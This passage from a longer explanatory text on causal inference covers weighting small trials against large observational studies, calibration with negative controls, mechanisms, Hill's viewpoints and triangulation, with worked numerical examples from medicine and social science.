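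Better design probably also explains part of the improvement since Hemkens's 16 cases. Many older studies counted survivors the way the hormone studies did. When researchers used a Swedish registry to copy the IDEAL trial, which compared early and late dialysis for kidney failure, they got a ratio for deaths of about 0.96, in line with the trial. Conventional analyses that introduced survivor bias reversed the association. Nobody can say how much of the improvement is due to design until researchers have made many more forecasts.

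Finally, researchers can calculate agreement only for questions that someone has studied both ways. Wang and Schneeweiss chose trials whose patients, drugs and outcomes they could identify in insurance records, and dropped those for which they could not balance the main confounders. Wang, Tang and colleagues excluded studies of diet, behaviour, education and public policy. The 79% rate therefore applies to carefully copied trials, nearly all of them of drugs, in which doctors often had several reasonable options. Economists and advertisers cannot use it to judge how far to trust estimates of the effects of job training or advertising campaigns. In studies of those, the people who got the treatment differed from the rest in ways that nobody recorded well, and the observational estimates agreed with experiments much less closely.

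## How should experiments, predictions and statistical estimates be combined?

A ministry may have a small trial that finds a modest benefit and a study of a million records that finds a large one. Both results have some value. A small trial may not measure the effect precisely, and good observational studies of drugs often get results close to those of the trials they copy, so the ministry has to decide how much weight to give the records.

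### Weighing a small trial against a large study

Gerber, Green and Kaplan (2004) proposed a formal answer in *The illusion of learning from observational research*. Suppose a trial estimates an effect of 2 with a variance of 1 (the variance is the square of the standard error), and a much larger observational study estimates an effect of 5 with a variance of 0.04. The trial's estimate is right on average, but confounding may have biased the observational estimate by an unknown amount.

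Let V_e be the variance of the trial's estimate and V_o that of the observational estimate. Let V_b measure how uncertain the researcher is about the bias, and assume for now that the bias is as likely to be positive as negative, so its expected value is zero. If the observational estimate gets a weight of p and the trial gets 1 − p, the variance of the combined estimate is

p²(V_o + V_b) + (1 − p)²V_e.

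This is smallest when

p = V_e / (V_e + V_o + V_b).

The combined estimate is then 5p + 2(1 − p). It depends heavily on V_b.

| V_b | Weight on the observational study | Combined estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (certainly no bias) | 0.96 | 4.88 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 2.60 | 0.90 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |

In the middle row, the researcher thinks the bias is probably between −4 and 4. Recruiting more people for the observational study would hardly help, because even with no chance error it would get a weight of only 1 / (1 + 4) = 0.2. In the last row, the researcher has no idea how large the bias might be, so the large study adds nothing. Gerber and colleagues called this the illusion of learning from observational research, and argued that under such conditions nearly all research money should go to experiments.

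The first row is hard to believe in this case, because the two estimates differ by 3 and chance alone would produce such a large gap only about once in 300 tries. But the last row is extreme too. In *Bias, Learning, and Observational Research*, Pepinsky summarises a reply from a joint paper with Andrew Little, which is that someone with no prior beliefs about an effect or the bias would find a huge result no more surprising than zero, and that real researchers aren't like that. Epidemiologists in the 1950s did not know how much confounding there was in studies of smoking, but they could use Cornfield's inequality to calculate how much it would take to explain the results.

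### Learning how large the bias is

The assumption that the bias averages zero is often wrong. Observational studies of online advertising, for example, tend to overestimate its effect. If researchers knew the average bias, they could subtract it before combining the estimates. Wu, Salazar and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Learning from Observational Data*, worked out when researchers can estimate that average from data.

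Collecting more observational studies does not move the combined estimate away from the trial's result if the studies' average bias has to be estimated by comparing them with that trial. Suppose four studies give estimates of 4.5, 4.8, 5.2 and 5.5, each with a variance of 0.04, and the trial's estimate is 2. The studies average 5, so the average bias that best fits the data is 3. Subtracting 3 from each study brings their average to 2, the same as the trial's estimate. The combined estimate is therefore 2, and it would be 2 whatever the four studies had found.

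The standard error, however, falls from 1 to about 0.2. The four studies agree closely with one another, so the calculation treats them as precise evidence, even though the researcher used the trial to correct them. Wu and colleagues proved that this happens generally. Fitting the average bias from the same studies brings back the illusion and adds false confidence.

They recommend calibration studies, which use the same observational method on treatments known to have no effect. These are negative controls, but researchers use a whole set of them to learn the average size of the bias and how much it varies. Suppose that the calibration studies show an average bias of 2.5 with a variance of 0.25. The corrected observational estimate is 5 − 2.5 = 2.5, and its weight is 1 / (1 + 0.04 + 0.25) ≈ 0.78. The combined estimate is

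0.78 × 2.5 + 0.22 × 2 ≈ 2.39,

with a standard error of about 0.47, less than half that of the trial alone.

Wu and colleagues tested the method on data from a water utility near Atlanta. In 2007 the utility had sent about 11,700 randomly chosen households letters comparing their water use with the typical use in their county. The researchers divided the data into 100 parts and kept one as a small experiment. They turned the other 99 into imitation observational studies by making heavy water users more likely to have received the letter and then ignoring past use in the analysis. For the calibration studies, they used the same rule to assign an imaginary treatment.

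| Data | Estimated change in water use | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Whole experiment | −0.48 | −0.86 to −0.10 |
| One part of the experiment | −1.40 | −4.89 to 2.08 |
| That part and 99 studies, with the bias fitted from the same studies | −1.40 | −1.84 to −0.97 |
| That part and 99 studies, with the bias fitted from calibration studies | −0.58 | −0.90 to −0.27 |

The estimate in the third row is precise but wrong, since its margin of error excludes the result of the whole experiment. The estimate in the last row is close to that result, but the test was easy because the researchers deliberately gave the real and placebo treatments the same bias.

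In practice, researchers have to assume that the biases in the calibration studies come from the same distribution as the bias in the study they want to correct. If the average bias in that study were really 1 rather than 2.5, the combined estimate in the example should be about 3.55, not 2.39. The assumption is plausible in some research on voting. People who answer phone calls urging them to vote may be more likely to vote even without the call. To estimate this bias, researchers can phone a random group about something unrelated to the election and compare those who answer with similar people who got no call. People probably pick up the phone before they know what the caller wants, so the bias should be about the same for both kinds of call. It is much harder to know whether the patients who take a set of harmless drugs are similar to those who take a new heart drug.

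Calibration also changes how a research budget should be spent. With V_b at 4, an observational study in the example adds about as much precision as a quarter of another trial, so it is worth funding only if it costs less than a quarter as much as a trial. When the average bias is known and V_b is 0.25, the study adds as much precision as 3.4 trials, though the cost of the calibration studies offsets part of that gain.

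### When the trial is the wrong trial

All these calculations assume that the trial estimates the effect the researcher wants to know. In *RCTs versus Observational Research*, the political scientist Christopher Achen objects that Gerber and colleagues include a bias term in their formula for observational studies but not for experiments, although experiments have problems with external validity. For example, a trial of ways to increase turnout in a Republican primary in Michigan includes no Democrats and nobody from Louisiana, so no statistical adjustment of its data can show how Democrats in Louisiana would respond at a general election.

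Achen adds a term, V_x, for uncertainty about how far the effect in the trial differs from the effect in the population of interest. The weight on the observational study becomes

(V_e + V_x) / (V_e + V_x + V_o + V_b).

If V_x and V_b are both 4 in the earlier example, the weight on the observational study rises from 0.20 to 0.55 and the combined estimate from 2.60 to 3.66. The standard error also rises, from 0.90 to about 1.5, because neither study is a reliable guide. If a researcher were certain that the observational study had no bias and had no idea whether the trial's result applied elsewhere, the trial would get no weight. Achen calls this mirror image an illusion of experimental learning and thinks it is as misleading as the original illusion.

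He concludes that the mathematics "brings us no real news". That seems too harsh, since the formula shows that a larger sample does not remove either kind of bias, and that a researcher needs to estimate V_x and V_b. Repeating a trial in several places gives an idea of V_x, as with the 29 estimates of the effect of paying parents to send children to school. Calibration studies give an idea of V_b. A researcher who can run the trial in the population of interest can remove most of V_x, but there is no equally direct way to remove confounding.

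### Letting the trial set the weight

Another approach, from *Cross-Validated Causal Inference* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), uses the trial's own data to decide how much weight to give the observational data. The researcher splits the trial's participants into, say, five groups. For each possible weight, the researcher combines four of the groups with the observational data and checks how well the result matches the estimate from the fifth, repeating this until each group has been left out once. The researcher then applies the weight with the smallest average error to all the data. The method thus chooses the weight by how well the combined data predict the result in people left out of the calculation.

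Yang and colleagues tried this on LaLonde's job-training data. Without adjustment for background, the method gave the surveys a weight close to zero. After adjustment for age, schooling, past earnings and other characteristics, the average weight rose to 0.77 in one version of the analysis. The higher weight reflects that adjustment made the surveys more useful.

Noticing this did not always lead to better estimates. Yang and colleagues also generated artificial data that resembled LaLonde's, so that they knew the true effect. The method had a smaller typical error than the trial alone in only one of six comparisons. In a wider set of simulations, its average squared error was 10 to 35% lower than that of the trial alone when the bias was about 0.8 times the trial's standard error, but 1.2 to 1.8 times as large when the bias was twice the standard error.

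A small trial can reveal only large biases. If the trial's standard error is 1, it can't reliably detect a bias of 2, yet a bias of 2 is enough to spoil the combined estimate. A larger trial would detect it, but would also make the observational data less necessary. Yang and colleagues proved that the error of the combined estimate still shrinks as the trial grows, however biased the observational data are. Calibration studies can do more because they add new information about the bias.

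### Does a causal claim need a mechanism?

These formulas combine estimates of a single number. Much of the evidence about cholera and smoking was of other kinds, such as Snow's reasoning about the gut and the experiments with tar on mice. Russo and Williamson (2007), in *Interpreting Causality in the Health Sciences*, argued that medical researchers need both evidence that the cause and the effect go together and evidence of a mechanism, a process by which the cause produces the effect, to establish a causal claim.

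Philosophers call this the Russo–Williamson thesis. In 2023 Shan and Williamson, in *Evidential Pluralism in the Social Sciences*, extended it to subjects such as economics and law under the name evidential pluralism. To establish a causal claim, they argue, a researcher normally has to show that the cause and effect are correlated in the right way, and that some mechanism links them and can account for the size of the correlation. They therefore want reviewers of policy research to assess studies of mechanisms alongside trials and other studies of association. One of their cases is Jeremy Weinstein's argument that well-funded rebel groups attract self-interested recruits, who then abuse civilians. His evidence included a comparison of civil wars between 1945 and 2000 and detailed work on who joined the rebels in Uganda and Mozambique and how they behaved.

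The two requirements make up for each other's weaknesses, since a correlation may be due to confounding and a mechanism may make no overall difference, as perhaps with the payments to released prisoners. The condition about size matters too. Suppose that the vitamin pill improves health by only one percentage point, and that careful habits account for the other 29 points of the difference between takers and non-takers. There is both a correlation and a mechanism, but anyone who combined them without checking the size would expect thirty times the pill's actual effect.

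Critics mostly object that the requirement of a mechanism is too strict. *Inferring causation in epidemiology* (2011) contrasts a "mechanistic stance", which accepts a causal claim only when someone has identified the mechanism, with a "black box stance", which relies on associations without requiring an explanation of what lies behind them. It argues that the mechanistic stance is a bad method. Doctors were right to tell people to stop smoking in 1964, decades before anyone had identified the mechanism. Describing a possible mechanism is also not enough to establish a causal claim. Researchers who studied British civil servants found that those in lower grades had worse health, then looked for ways stress might make people ill. Evidence that stress *can* make people ill doesn't show that it *did* so among the civil servants.

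Evidential pluralists can reply that they require only evidence that *some* mechanism exists, not knowledge of its details. On this view, studies of association can be evidence of a mechanism. By 1964 they had made every explanation other than smoking so unlikely that some process had to link smoke to cancer. This reply accounts for the smoking case but makes the thesis much less demanding. If a good trial can establish both the correlation and the existence of a mechanism, then requiring a mechanism is little more than requiring that the correlation is not due to chance, bias or confounding, a requirement nobody disputes.

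A more modest view is that knowledge of mechanisms is often useful but never necessary. It helps most when researchers need to know whether a result will hold elsewhere, because they then know what to look for in the new place. It is a poor guide to whether a treatment does more good than harm, as the beta-carotene trials showed.

### Hill's nine viewpoints

Hill, who had studied smoking with Doll, gave a lecture on how to decide whether an association is causal, *The environment and disease* (Hill, 1965). He considered the decisive question to be a practical one, whether the disease would become more or less common if someone changed the suspected cause. He suggested looking at an association from nine viewpoints before answering, and warned that tests of statistical significance could not answer the question.

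More than fifty years later, *Assessing causality in epidemiology* (Shimonovich, Pearce and colleagues, 2020) compared the nine with newer methods, including causal graphs. The last column of the table gives its conclusions.

| Viewpoint | Example | Value today |
|---|---|---|
| Strength | Smokers had about nine times the risk of lung cancer | High, especially with a calculation of how strong a confounder would have to be |
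| Consistency | Studies of patients and of doctors gave similar results | Better to ask whether the effect should be the same in each population |
| Specificity | Nickel refiners had more of certain cancers but not of other diseases | Low, since most causes have several effects; negative controls are more useful |
| Temporality | Doctors reported their smoking before they fell ill | Essential, though the order can be hard to establish |
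| Dose and response | Heavier smokers had more lung cancer | Lower than people think, because confounding often produces the same pattern |
| Plausibility | Tobacco tar caused cancer in mice | High, if researchers spell out the assumed process |
| Coherence | Lung cancer became common after cigarettes did | Low |
| Experiment | People who stopped smoking had a lower risk | High |
| Analogy | After thalidomide, doctors should be quicker to suspect other drugs in pregnancy | Low |

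Hill did not mean his viewpoints as a checklist, although *The Bradford Hill considerations on causality* points out that being treated as one made his lecture famous. Counting how many were met would have misled anyone assessing beta-carotene. Before the trials, the association met most of them, but it was not very strong and had no experimental support, and those two viewpoints turned out to matter most. Hill gave no weights, so a reader has to judge which viewpoints are important in each case.

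Medical reviewers now often use the GRADE scheme, which does have weights. Evidence from randomised trials starts with a rating of high certainty, and other evidence with a rating of low. Reviewers lower the rating if, for example, the studies conflict or concern the wrong kind of patient, and can raise it if the effect is large or increases with the dose. The lower starting point is a rough version of a large V_b in the formula of Gerber and colleagues. This rule is simple, but it gives the same starting point to studies whose likely biases are very different. Raising the rating for a dose-response pattern is also questionable, since confounding can produce one.

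### Triangulation

In discussing consistency, Hill said that he would give a good deal of weight to similar results reached in quite different ways. Lawlor, Tilling and Davey Smith (2017), in *Triangulation in aetiological epidemiology*, turned this idea into a method, which compares the results of approaches whose main sources of bias are different and, as far as anyone knows, unrelated. The approaches have to address the same causal question, and researchers should state the main biases of each one and, where possible, the direction in which each bias would push the result.

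Repeating a study with the same design doesn't meet this standard, because the new study will probably have the same bias. Running several statistical methods on one dataset doesn't meet it either, because none of them can adjust for something that nobody recorded. In some of Imbens and Xu's analyses of the job-training data, every method gave an estimate with the wrong sign.

Combining approaches is especially useful when their biases are in opposite directions. Suppose one study compares people who choose to take vitamins with people who don't. The takers are more careful about their health, so the study will make vitamins look too good. Another study looks at people whose doctors recommended vitamins because they were unwell, so it will make vitamins look too bad. If the first study finds a benefit of 10 points and the second a benefit of 4, the true benefit should be between 4 and 10.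 This conclusion requires knowing only the directions of the biases, not their sizes, but it assumes that vitamins work equally well in both groups.

Wu and colleagues point out that some advocates of combining methods have relied on a much stronger assumption, that the biases will cancel out. Biases can differ without cancelling out. For example, three studies with biases of +1, +2 and +3 have an average bias of +2. But triangulation as Lawlor and colleagues describe it doesn't need this assumption, because it doesn't average the results.

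Studies can also disagree because they measure different things. Some people inherit variants that keep their cholesterol slightly low from birth. In 2012 Brian Ference and colleagues calculated that these variants reduced the risk of heart disease by about 55% for each millimole per litre of cholesterol lowered, while drugs taken later in life reduced it by about a quarter for the same change. Both figures may be right, because the inherited variants act for decades and the drug trials lasted a few years. Lawlor and colleagues therefore include the length and timing of exposure among their criteria.

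A researcher who looks through existing studies for different approaches can easily stop searching once the results agree. *A guide for planning triangulation studies to investigate complex causal questions* recommends choosing the approaches in advance, carrying them out together and then interpreting all the results. Like committing to a prediction, this makes it harder to leave out results that don't fit.

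### Is agreement a severe test?

By Mayo's standard, agreement among methods is a severe test of a causal claim if the methods would probably have disagreed had the claim been false. As with Fisher's elaborate theories, much depends on whether one bias could explain everything. If three studies of a useless treatment each have a one in five chance of showing a benefit, and their biases are unrelated, all three will do so only 0.8% of the time. But suppose there is also a 10% chance that the studies share a bias nobody has noticed, which would make all of them show a benefit. The probability of agreement is then

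0.1 + 0.9 × 0.008 ≈ 0.107.

If each study would detect a real effect nine times in ten and the studies' biases are unrelated, they are about ninety times as likely to agree that there is an effect when it is real as when it isn't. With the possible shared bias, that ratio falls to about seven. Adding more studies can't bring the chance of false agreement below 10%, because the shared bias would affect all of them. So a researcher who already has three studies may learn more from looking for what they have in common than from adding a fourth.

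Agreement about the size of an effect is a stricter test of a causal claim than agreement about its direction. Several biased studies could easily all find some benefit, but unrelated biases are unlikely to produce the same estimate. A true claim may still fail this test, since a treatment can have different effects in different populations.

Predicted disagreement can be an even better test. In rich countries, children whose mothers breastfed them tend to weigh less and to score higher on intelligence tests. Better-off mothers in those countries are more likely to breastfeed, so wealth could explain both associations. In 2011 Marie-Jo Brion and colleagues compared children in Britain with children in Pelotas, a Brazilian city where better-off mothers were not much more likely to breastfeed. If wealth had produced the associations, they should have disappeared in Pelotas. The association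 with weight disappeared, but the association with intelligence remained.

A randomised experiment in Belarus, led by Michael Kramer, had used a completely different method. Hospitals drew lots to decide which would encourage breastfeeding, and the researchers followed about 17,000 children. At age six, children from the hospitals that had encouraged it weighed about the same as the others but scored higher on intelligence tests. The two studies agreed on which association was causal and which was not, and it is hard to think of a single bias that would produce that pattern in both places. The finding about weight is more secure, because the doctors who gave the intelligence tests knew which hospitals had encouraged breastfeeding, and scoring such a test takes more judgement than reading a scale.
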